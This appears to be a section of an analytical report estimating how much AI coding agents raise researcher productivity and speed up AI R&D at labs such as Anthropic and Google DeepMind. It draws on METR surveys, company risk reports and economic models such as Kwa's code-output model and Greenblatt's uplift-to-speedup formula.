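The size of the gain workers report depends heavily on how the question is worded. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. Their median estimate was that their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

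One of the value questions asked how many months people would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to the second question, since several people have to coordinate, but found no clear sign of this. A third question asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The answers should have matched those about months but noticeably did not.

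METR gives an example of how a large speedup can add little value. Suppose an academic spends 36 hours of a week on their usual work, at the usual pace, and the other 4 hours using AI to make a website that would have taken 120 hours without it. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the academic can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9 times. But they would never have made the website without AI, and if it matters little, the week was worth about as much as any other.

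METR suspects that some of Anthropic's survey respondents answer by estimating how long everything they now do would take by hand. The condition in the March 2026 poll was meant to prevent this. But people who had not written code themselves for months would still have had to imagine what they would have produced in March without AI, with no recent experience to compare with.

People asked about their whole job may also answer for the part that changed most. A researcher on the sparse attention project who thinks mainly of coding could answer "12 times" instead of "2.2 times". Someone trying a new model for the first time is especially likely to do this, because they have not yet noticed which slow steps remain.

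METR's respondents estimated their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers roughly the period of METR's trial, in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The survey respondents were different people and may have recalled their 2025 gain correctly, but they could be overestimating their gain for 2026 as the trial's developers did.

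METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew the trial's result well, or they may have overcorrected. Their work may also have differed from that of the other groups. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation.

METR also examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In one other case, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity rather than value.

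The survey may also have over-represented people who had thought a lot about AI, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while METR's staff and their contacts replied far more often. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which at least suggests they believed the tools were valuable. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because some people named sums larger than their estimated pay.

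METR recommends that labs ask about value rather than speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity rather than individual staff. A manager can compare what a team delivered this quarter with what it delivered two years ago. But a manager at Anthropic would have to separate the effect of agents from that of the team becoming much larger and more senior.

### Surveys about replacing researchers

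Anthropic also asks its staff whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. It uses the answers to judge whether its models could automate research, which it treats as a possible source of catastrophic risk. Staff who underestimate the model make it look safe, so these surveys can err in the opposite direction from surveys about productivity.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 report. Sixteen staff had answered questions about Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

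The survey's title and opening lines told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could lead people to understate the model's abilities.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR warned that following up only with people whose answers implied higher risk could lower the result, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

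METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. The survey alone would not have persuaded it. METR also objected that a model could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. If agents did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even with people still choosing the direction.

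In April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 people similar questions about Mythos Preview. Although a larger group had just said that the model quadrupled their output, only one of the 18 thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic did not follow up with them, but suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. Staff said the model's main weaknesses included taste, checking its own work and managing a vague week-long task.

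### What the companies say about their pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 that coding models were giving the company a total speedup of 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

Anthropic watches for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that roughly two years of progress happen in one. In April, its system card for Mythos Preview estimated that the gains its staff reported would raise the overall pace by a factor of less than 2. One reason is that promising ideas need large experiments, which take computing power. Another is that further research effort brings diminishing returns, so doubling everyone's productivity would not double the rate of progress.

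Anthropic combines the results of hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and these scores began to rise faster around Mythos Preview. The recent trend was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on when the company took the change to have begun. On its face, this looks like the doubling Anthropic was watching for.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused it. The company interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said the models of the time had not helped them much. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the advances are secret. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller or different than people first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried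 out an approach that a person had specified.

The company also argued that the faster climb reflected help from earlier models, and so was not evidence about Mythos Preview's own effect. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) counters that if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

Anthropic went slightly further in its August 2026 Risk Report, saying that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" and reports that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was still below this threshold. In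 April, Anthropic was already less confident than it had been for any earlier model. The August report also covers an unreleased model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

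A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

OpenAI does not appear to have published an estimate of either researcher uplift or R&D speedup. Its detailed figures measure how much its researchers use agents rather than how much the agents achieve. This is a large gap in the evidence, since OpenAI's researchers seem to rely on agents about as heavily as Anthropic's do.

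### Which claims conflict

Sorting the claims by what they measure removes some of the apparent contradictions:

| What the claim measures | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on one task: making training code run faster | 52 times, against 4 times for a person in four to eight hours | Anthropic |
| Speed on all current tasks, technical workers | 3 times | METR |
| Researcher uplift, technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
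| Researcher uplift at Anthropic, March 2026 | about 4 times | Anthropic |
| Researcher uplift at Anthropic, outside guess, April 2026 | about 1.55 times | Redwood Research |
| R&D speedup at Anthropic, February 2026 | 1.15 to 1.2 times | Amodei |
| R&D speedup at Anthropic, April and August 2026 | less than 2 times | Anthropic, Benzinga |
| R&D speedup at Google DeepMind, October 2026 | none significant | Decrypt |

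The first row also differs from the others in that it describes how much faster the code ran, not how much time anyone saved.

Anthropic's fourfold uplift and its speedup of less than two can both be true. Redwood Research doubts the fourfold figure, but calculates that a true fourfold uplift would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, after accounting for the role of computing power.

The two organisations do disagree about the uplift itself. Redwood Research defines it as how much faster everyone at the company would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to get the same benefit without AI as they get from the AI they have now. By that definition, it guesses that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic an uplift of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also believes that well-informed Anthropic staff who have thought about the question would answer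 closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Part of this disagreement may come from how uplift is defined. An uplift of 4 in Redwood Research's sense is worth more than making the company four times as large, because four people cannot share one train of thought. It is worth far more than finishing last week's tasks four times as fast, since some of those tasks were worth doing only because an agent reduced the effort they took. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic first published the fourfold figure without the question it was based on. Anthropic later gave more detail in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

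Redwood Research calls its guess imprecise and bases it partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, who may not be typical. The condition in Anthropic's poll also excludes some of the low-value work that would explain a gap between 1.55 and 4. A figure between the two, probably closer to 1.55, fits METR's finding that respondents gave answers of 2 or less when asked about value. But those respondents did not have Mythos Preview, and lab staff may well gain more than they do.

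Estimates differ most sharply on how much uplift a lab would need to double its pace. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff reported, or about 40x. Redwood Research puts the figure at about 5.3x and interprets the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, as implying about 8x.

An uplift of 40 is a little over five doublings. If each doubling raises the pace of progress by the same percentage, Anthropic's estimate implies about 14% per doubling. The survey's uplift of 4 would then make progress about 30% faster. An uplift of 2, the median for Opus 4.6, would make it about 14% faster, close to the figure Amodei gave that month. Anthropic's figures are therefore consistent with one another, but only if research depends much less on people's output than Redwood Research thinks.

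If Redwood Research's arithmetic is right, a lab whose staff truly had an uplift of 4 would already be most of the way to a doubling. Redwood said such a result would lead it to expect fully automated coding in about 1.3 years rather than four. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's August statement implies that uplift was still below about 5.3, months after staff had put it at 4 and while agents were improving quickly.

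Google DeepMind's two statements are harder to reconcile, because both concern the pace of the lab as a whole. Progress might have slowed without AI as good ideas became harder to find, so AI could be a major factor in recent gains even if the overall trend stayed steady. Agents could also help the lab release models more often without making each year's improvement any larger. Or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely in an interview about his company's products.

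The difference between the labs may also be smaller than it sounds. Google looked for acceleration in a capability score and found none, while Anthropic found a sharp rise in its own score and attributed it to people. Neither score separates the effect of AI help from the effects of new chips, new staff or a lucky discovery. Anthropic's statement that its research is "significantly faster" therefore depends on the company's judgment of what would have happened without AI, the same judgment that developers in METR's study got wrong about their own work.

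## How much more can a fixed staff produce when coding gets cheaper?

If researchers spend half of a 40-hour week coding and agents make coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 22.5 hours. The researchers can then do 1.78 times as much each week. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their output, because the other half of the work would still take 20 hours.

This rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who used it to explain why extra processors speed up a program less than people hope. If coding takes a share β of the hours and becomes g times as fast, output rises by a factor of

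1 ÷ (1 − β + β/g)

With β = 0.5 and g = 8, that is 1 ÷ 0.5625, or 1.78.

The law assumes that people keep the same mix of work, so total code would also rise only 1.78-fold, and could never more than double. But Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026. With an unchanged mix, that would be possible only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of everyone's time before agents. More likely, staff now produce much more code for each hour they spend on other work, so estimating their total output requires putting a value on the extra code.

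### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR (2026) separates three ways of measuring the gain from AI:

- **Old tasks:** how many times faster people could finish the work they did before AI
- **New tasks:** how many times longer the work they do now would take without AI
- **Value:** how many times more valuable their output is, after they have changed what they work on

Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. An agent halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. METR shows that the gain in value lies between these figures if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce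 the most value. The range widens when AI speeds up one task a lot. If pull requests became five times as fast and the engineer wrote 20 a day, the gain would be 67% on the old day's work and 200% on the new day's.

By Amdahl's law, the researchers who code eight times as fast have a gain of 1.78 times on old tasks. If they still spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, they produce code that would have taken 160 hours by hand, plus 20 hours of other work. That is 180 hours of work in 40 hours, so the gain on new tasks is 4.5 times. The gain in value is between 1.78 and 4.5 times, depending on how useful the additional code is.

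METR estimated from its own staff's transcripts that tasks done with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The estimates cover only new tasks that people chose to do with an agent, so they are weak evidence of the gain in value.

### Kwa's model

In July 2026, Kwa used the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much each Anthropic researcher's valuable output had grown. He assumed that lines of code were as good and as compact as those written before 2025, and that AI helped only with coding. Like Redwood Research, he defined uplift as how much faster people would have to work without AI to produce as much.

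The simplest version of the model uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs two inputs:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, and N is the amount of everything else researchers produce, such as plans and analyses. β is the share of time researchers spent coding before agents. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

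This is higher than the 1.78 from Amdahl's law because, in the formula, extra code raises output even when nobody does any extra thinking. Each additional line adds less than the one before. Doubling the code raises output by 41%, but raising it another 41% requires doubling the code again, which takes twice as many new lines as the first doubling.

#### How easily code can replace other work

Kwa then varies the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. In the sparse attention project, coding and thinking are complements if every test depends on a carefully chosen question. They are closer to substitutes if a researcher can have agents code fifty versions and see which one works, instead of working out beforehand which is best. The general formula is

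Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0, extra code is useless without extra thinking, as in Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. The higher σ is, the more easily code replaces other work.

The value of σ also affects how people divide their time. If σ is below 1, they spend less time coding as it gets faster, because other work now limits their output. If σ is above 1, they spend more time coding, because it has become a better use of their time. If σ is 1, the share of time they spend coding stays the same.

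The increase in total code therefore depends on both speed and hours. If M is the increase in total code and g is the increase in code per hour spent coding, then

M = g × (coding share now ÷ coding share before)

Anthropic published M but not g or the coding shares. For each value of σ, Kwa finds the g that would produce eight times as much code, assuming researchers divide their time in the best way. He then calculates uplift, U, from

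U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

For example, if σ is 2, researchers must have become 4.8 times as fast per coding hour, and they would raise their coding time from 50% of the week to 83%. They would then produce 8 times as much code (4.8 × 83/50), and the formula gives an uplift of 2.91.

| σ | Increase in code per coding hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
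| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 times | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 times | 70% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

#### Why the answers are so similar

Uplift stays close to 2.83 even though the speeds and time shares in the table differ greatly. If σ is low, extra code adds little value, so people would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their coding hours for other work. If σ is high, extra code is more valuable, but people would spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup would explain the eightfold rise.

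The two effects almost cancel because 8 is close to e², about 7.39. Kwa shows that when code rises by a factor of e², the effects cancel exactly for values of σ near 1. When code rises by a factor of 8, uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for any σ from 0.5 to 2.

Coding speed alone would give a much less certain answer. If researchers wrote eight times as much code per hour, the same formula would give an uplift of 2.2 for a σ of 0.5 and 4.5 for a σ of 2. Kwa therefore prefers to measure total code, because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time.

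Kwa uses the table to rule out low values of σ too. He considers it reasonable that Anthropic's staff code less than 23 times as fast per hour as before and spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies a σ of at least 0.5. Data on how researchers divide their time would narrow the range. If they still spend about half their time coding, σ is close to 1.

### The same model with 45 times as much code

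Kwa's post predates the 45-fold rise in code per engineer reported in Anthropic's prospectus. The table below is this report's own calculation. It uses Kwa's equations with M = 45 and keeps β at 0.5.

| σ | Increase in code per coding hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift with 45 times the code | Uplift with 8 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 550 times | 4% | 3.7 | 2.75 |
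| 1 | 45 times | 50% | 6.7 | 2.83 |
| 2 | about 23 times | 96% | 12.2 | 2.91 |

The highest estimate is now more than three times the lowest. Because 45 is far above 7.39, the two effects no longer cancel, and the answer depends heavily on a number nobody has measured.

None of the three rows is believable. With a σ of 0.5, the average engineer would spend about 1.6 hours a week on coding, including instructing agents, and in that time produce what used to take 900 hours. With a σ of 2, the engineer would spend more than 38 of 40 hours on coding, leaving almost no time for meetings, which have grown longer at Anthropic. In the middle row, the share of time spent coding is plausible, but uplift would have had to rise from 2.8 to 6.7 in one quarter. Anthropic said in August that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

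The strange results are a reason to doubt the line count more than the model. The equations assume that a line of code is worth about as much in both periods, which is hard to believe now that agents write so much. Anthropic's count of merged changes suggests that most of the extra code exists, but it doesn't show that it is as useful as before. Under Cobb–Douglas, uplift would have stayed at 2.83 if those 45 units of code were worth only as much as 8 earlier ones.

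But the model also looks weaker than it did at 8. Its estimates agreed across values of σ partly by luck, and Kwa called the agreement a mathematical coincidence. The model keeps σ constant however much code people add, but a researcher's first ten extra experiments may replace a lot of careful thought, while the next thousand may replace hardly any. The estimate of 2.83 for the second quarter could still be roughly right if the lines of code Anthropic counted then were comparable with earlier ones.

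### Is a line of code worth as much as before?

#### Longer code

In METR's trial from early 2025, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without it. Their pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. (This is a 95% confidence interval, and it is wide because the group was so small.)

Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, which would lower the uplift in the Cobb–Douglas model from 2.83 to 2.1. At the ends of the interval, the uplift would be 2.6 and 1.8.

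Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than about half of the eightfold rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times, although the newer models did not seem to write much longer code than earlier ones. He is not very confident in this argument, because researchers who get far more code from agents may stop reading it, which would let it grow longer.

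One reader of his post guessed that models wrote 25–66% more lines for the same function, and perhaps 50–100% more after counting tests and instruction files that a person would never have written. Another suggested that a lab have agents delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. If agents could delete half of the AI code but only a tenth of the human code, that would mean AI used about 1.8 times as many lines as people for the same amount of necessary code.

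#### Barely useful code

Code can also be compact and well written but hardly worth having. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use "Cadillac tasks" to mean work that people would never have done by hand but do a lot of once AI makes it easy. One of the two began building personal apps when Claude could make a working one from a single request. He had built almost none before, even after earlier tools made it easier, which suggests the apps were never worth much to him.

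In Kwa's model, each extra line of code is already worth less than the one before. Barely useful code lowers his estimate further only if the value of extra code falls faster than it does in the model. For example, Kwa says uplift could fall below 2 if AI made people more than 20 times as fast at writing code they would never have written by hand, and that code were only 5–20% as valuable as normal code.

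He also suggests a minimum value for such code. If an agent makes a dashboard 25 times as fast to build, an hour spent on it produces what used to take 25 hours. A sensible researcher would spend that hour on the dashboard only if it were worth at least as much as the core code they could write by hand in an hour. So the dashboard's code must be worth at least 4% as much as core code that takes the same time to write by hand. This argument fails if people build dashboards because they enjoy it.

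Evidence from outside the labs suggests that much of the extra code never reaches users. DeLong's *Programmer "Productivity"* quotes figures from John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times showing that coders created or edited almost 300% more files, but submitted only 150% more work for review and made 30% more full software releases. Downloads did not increase. In the Cobb–Douglas model, four times as much code would double total output, but releases rose by only 30%. Releases are an imperfect measure of output, since one release can contain more improvements than another, and a research lab's most useful code may never be released.

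#### High-stakes code

Agents probably save more time on a script for drawing charts than on code that controls a training run, where people have to check the details. Kwa extends his model by dividing coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work. He assumes that one kind can't easily replace the other, and that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If chart scripts became 27 times as fast to write, training code would become 3 times as fast to write.

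| Low-stakes share of coding time before agents | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 times | 2.1 times | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 times | 2.4 times | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 times | 2.8 times | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 times | 3.6 times | 2.66 |
| 10% | about 139 times | 5.2 times | 3.08 |

Kwa considers the last row implausible because of the speedup it requires. In the middle row, researchers would spend about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code, which would make up almost three-quarters of the lines. The value of all their code would rise about 6.2-fold instead of eightfold.

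If between 30% and 90% of coding time was low-stakes, uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines as necessary, the range falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Uplift also depends more on σ, which measures how easily one kind of code can replace the other, than it did in the simpler model. When 30% of coding time was low-stakes, changing σ moves uplift by up to 17%.

METR raises a similar problem with Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that Claude's chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. But the 80% comes from the requests people brought to Claude. A translator may finish one simple paragraph five times as fast without translating everything five times as fast. A lab would make the same mistake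 if it measured the speedup on chart scripts and applied it to all code.

### Time spent before and after agents

#### The guess that coding took half the time

Kwa tests many values of σ but always sets β to 0.5, though he says he is very uncertain about β and that a thorough analysis should vary it. The figures below come from applying his Cobb–Douglas formula and Amdahl's law to other coding shares.

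| Coding share before agents | Output if coding is 8 times as fast and the mix is fixed | Uplift with 8 times as much code |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 1.52 |
| 33% | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2.83 |
| 60% | 2.11 | 3.48 |

Microsoft's developers spent about 11% of their week on coding in 2024, or 20% including debugging. The 60% figure comes from the sparse attention researcher's estimate of how much of their time an agent could automate, including time spent running experiments. Uplift is above 2 only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time. At 8 times as much code, the guess about β therefore matters far more than σ. Better records of how staff worked in 2024 would improve the estimate more than another economic formula would.

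#### Unwise use of time

The model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done. Kwa calls this "somewhat dubious". Directing agents can be more fun than analysing a confusing result, so people may do too much of it. The developers in METR's trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and anyone who makes the same mistake will spend too much time on coding.

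One of Kwa's readers pointed out that merged code is also easy for managers and colleagues to see. This gives staff a reason to produce it even when it doesn't help research. Code written to impress a manager raises M, and under the model, that increase would count as evidence that code is valuable.

#### Help with other tasks

Kwa's main estimate leaves out agents' other work, such as reading papers, analysing results and answering questions. If AI made people 1.3 times as productive at everything besides coding, uplift in the Cobb–Douglas model would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March 2026 would require AI to double their output on other work as well as raise code output eightfold. A doubling seems high for people who still make most research decisions themselves.

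#### Whose code Anthropic counted

Anthropic divides its merged code by the number of "active contributors", which according to Kwa means everyone who submitted code in the past twelve months. This average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, but Kwa sees little reason to think they have.

The figure also covers the whole company. Some of the new code is for products such as Claude Code, which bring in customers but don't necessarily improve the next AI model. If agents help product engineers much more than researchers, the uplift in research is smaller than the model's estimate.

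### Disagreement about Kwa's estimate

After weighing these problems, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, and that about 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. He says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

His colleague Nate Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, "and then the argument falls apart". In the Cobb–Douglas model, 2.5 times as much code gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to the 1.55 that Redwood Research guessed for Anthropic in April. Rush was also more worried than Kwa about whose code the average covers.

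Kwa assumes that researchers use their time well, and infers that the extra code must be worth writing. One reader noticed that someone who doubts that code can replace so much other work could reason in reverse, and infer that researchers are using their time badly. An eightfold rise in code fits both explanations, so code counts alone can't show which is right.

A developer who works with agents said they produced a lot more code, but that overall productivity rose less than people might expect. Their team could test product ideas faster but did not come up with good ones any faster. In the model, that team has a low σ because extra code does little to make up for a shortage of good ideas.

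Rush's assumptions are as reasonable as Kwa's, and the evidence rules out neither. Most of the evidence fits an uplift between about 1.5 and 3 for the second quarter of 2026. The upper half of that range is possible only if coding took close to half of researchers' time before agents and most of the new lines of code are useful.

### From researcher uplift to faster progress

In an appendix to the Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt gives a formula for turning researcher uplift into R&D speedup:

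R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so if researchers worked twice as fast and had twice as much computing power, R&D would go twice as fast. If only the researchers speed up, the computing term stays at 1, and Kwa's uplift of 2.83 speeds up R&D by a factor of 2.83 to the power 0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace of R&D would take an uplift of about 3.5.

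Greenblatt adds a step that Kwa leaves out. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster research does not directly increase. An R&D speedup of 1.77 would therefore make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast (two-thirds of 1.77, plus one-third). This is why Kwa thinks Anthropic could reach its threshold of doubled progress at an uplift of about 3.5, while Greenblatt's figure is 5.3. Greenblatt's figure is the better match because Anthropic's threshold refers to the overall pace of AI progress.

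Kwa did not find even 1.77 reassuring, because computing power is growing too. He notes that it triples every year, and by this formula that growth alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, R&D would go about five times as fast as before, but only the doubling that came from AI would count toward Anthropic's threshold.

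#### Are the exponents right?

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing power somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. An uplift of 2.83 would make R&D 2.07 times as fast in the first case and 1.37 times as fast in the second.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a way to estimate such exponents from spending. If a lab divides its budget optimally, each input's exponent equals its share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a labour exponent of one-third, an uplift of 2.83 would make R&D only 1.41 times as fast.

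The comparison with Greenblatt's 0.55 is inexact because labour's share of a budget reflects the value of hiring more people, while his exponent applies to making the same people faster. Redwood Research values speed above extra staff, so its exponent should be higher than labour's share of the budget, but nobody has measured how much higher.

#### Can researchers replace computing power?

Fixed exponents also assume that σ between labour and computing power is 1, so that extra labour can always make up for some missing computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If labs responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that would suggest the two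 can substitute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu's simplest analysis gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour and computing power are good substitutes. But experiments have to grow as models grow, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. When they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, faster researchers would achieve nothing extra unless the lab could also run more large experiments.

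With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, a σ of 2.58 would turn an uplift of 2.83 into an R&D speedup of about 1.9, while a σ of zero would leave the pace unchanged. The true value could be anywhere between these, and the data are too poor to narrow it down. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to guess some of the wages. They also assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over the years could badly distort them, especially the one near zero.

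#### Other limits on progress

Coding agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the share itself. If agents took a tenth of the chips a lab used for experiments, a speedup of 1.77 would fall to 1.69 under Greenblatt's formula. A fair estimate of what agents contribute should subtract this loss.

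Gains can also run out when code reaches a hardware limit or when agents improve only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses half of a chip's capacity. Agents can at most double its efficiency, however many hours they work. If training has two necessary steps and agents improve only one, the other eventually limits the overall gain, much as non-coding work does in Amdahl's law.

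The gains would build on themselves only if each better model helped researchers enough to produce an even larger improvement in the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity would have to rise by at least 15% for every extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI had made staff four times as productive over that period, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. With Kwa's figure of 2.83 times, the rise would be less than 7%.

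Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and they expect the gain per point to be increasing. In a separate note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

One inexpensive way suggested for labs to learn more is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. An estimate of 46% more progress from doubling the researchers would imply an exponent of 0.55 for adding staff, while an estimate of 23% would imply 0.3.
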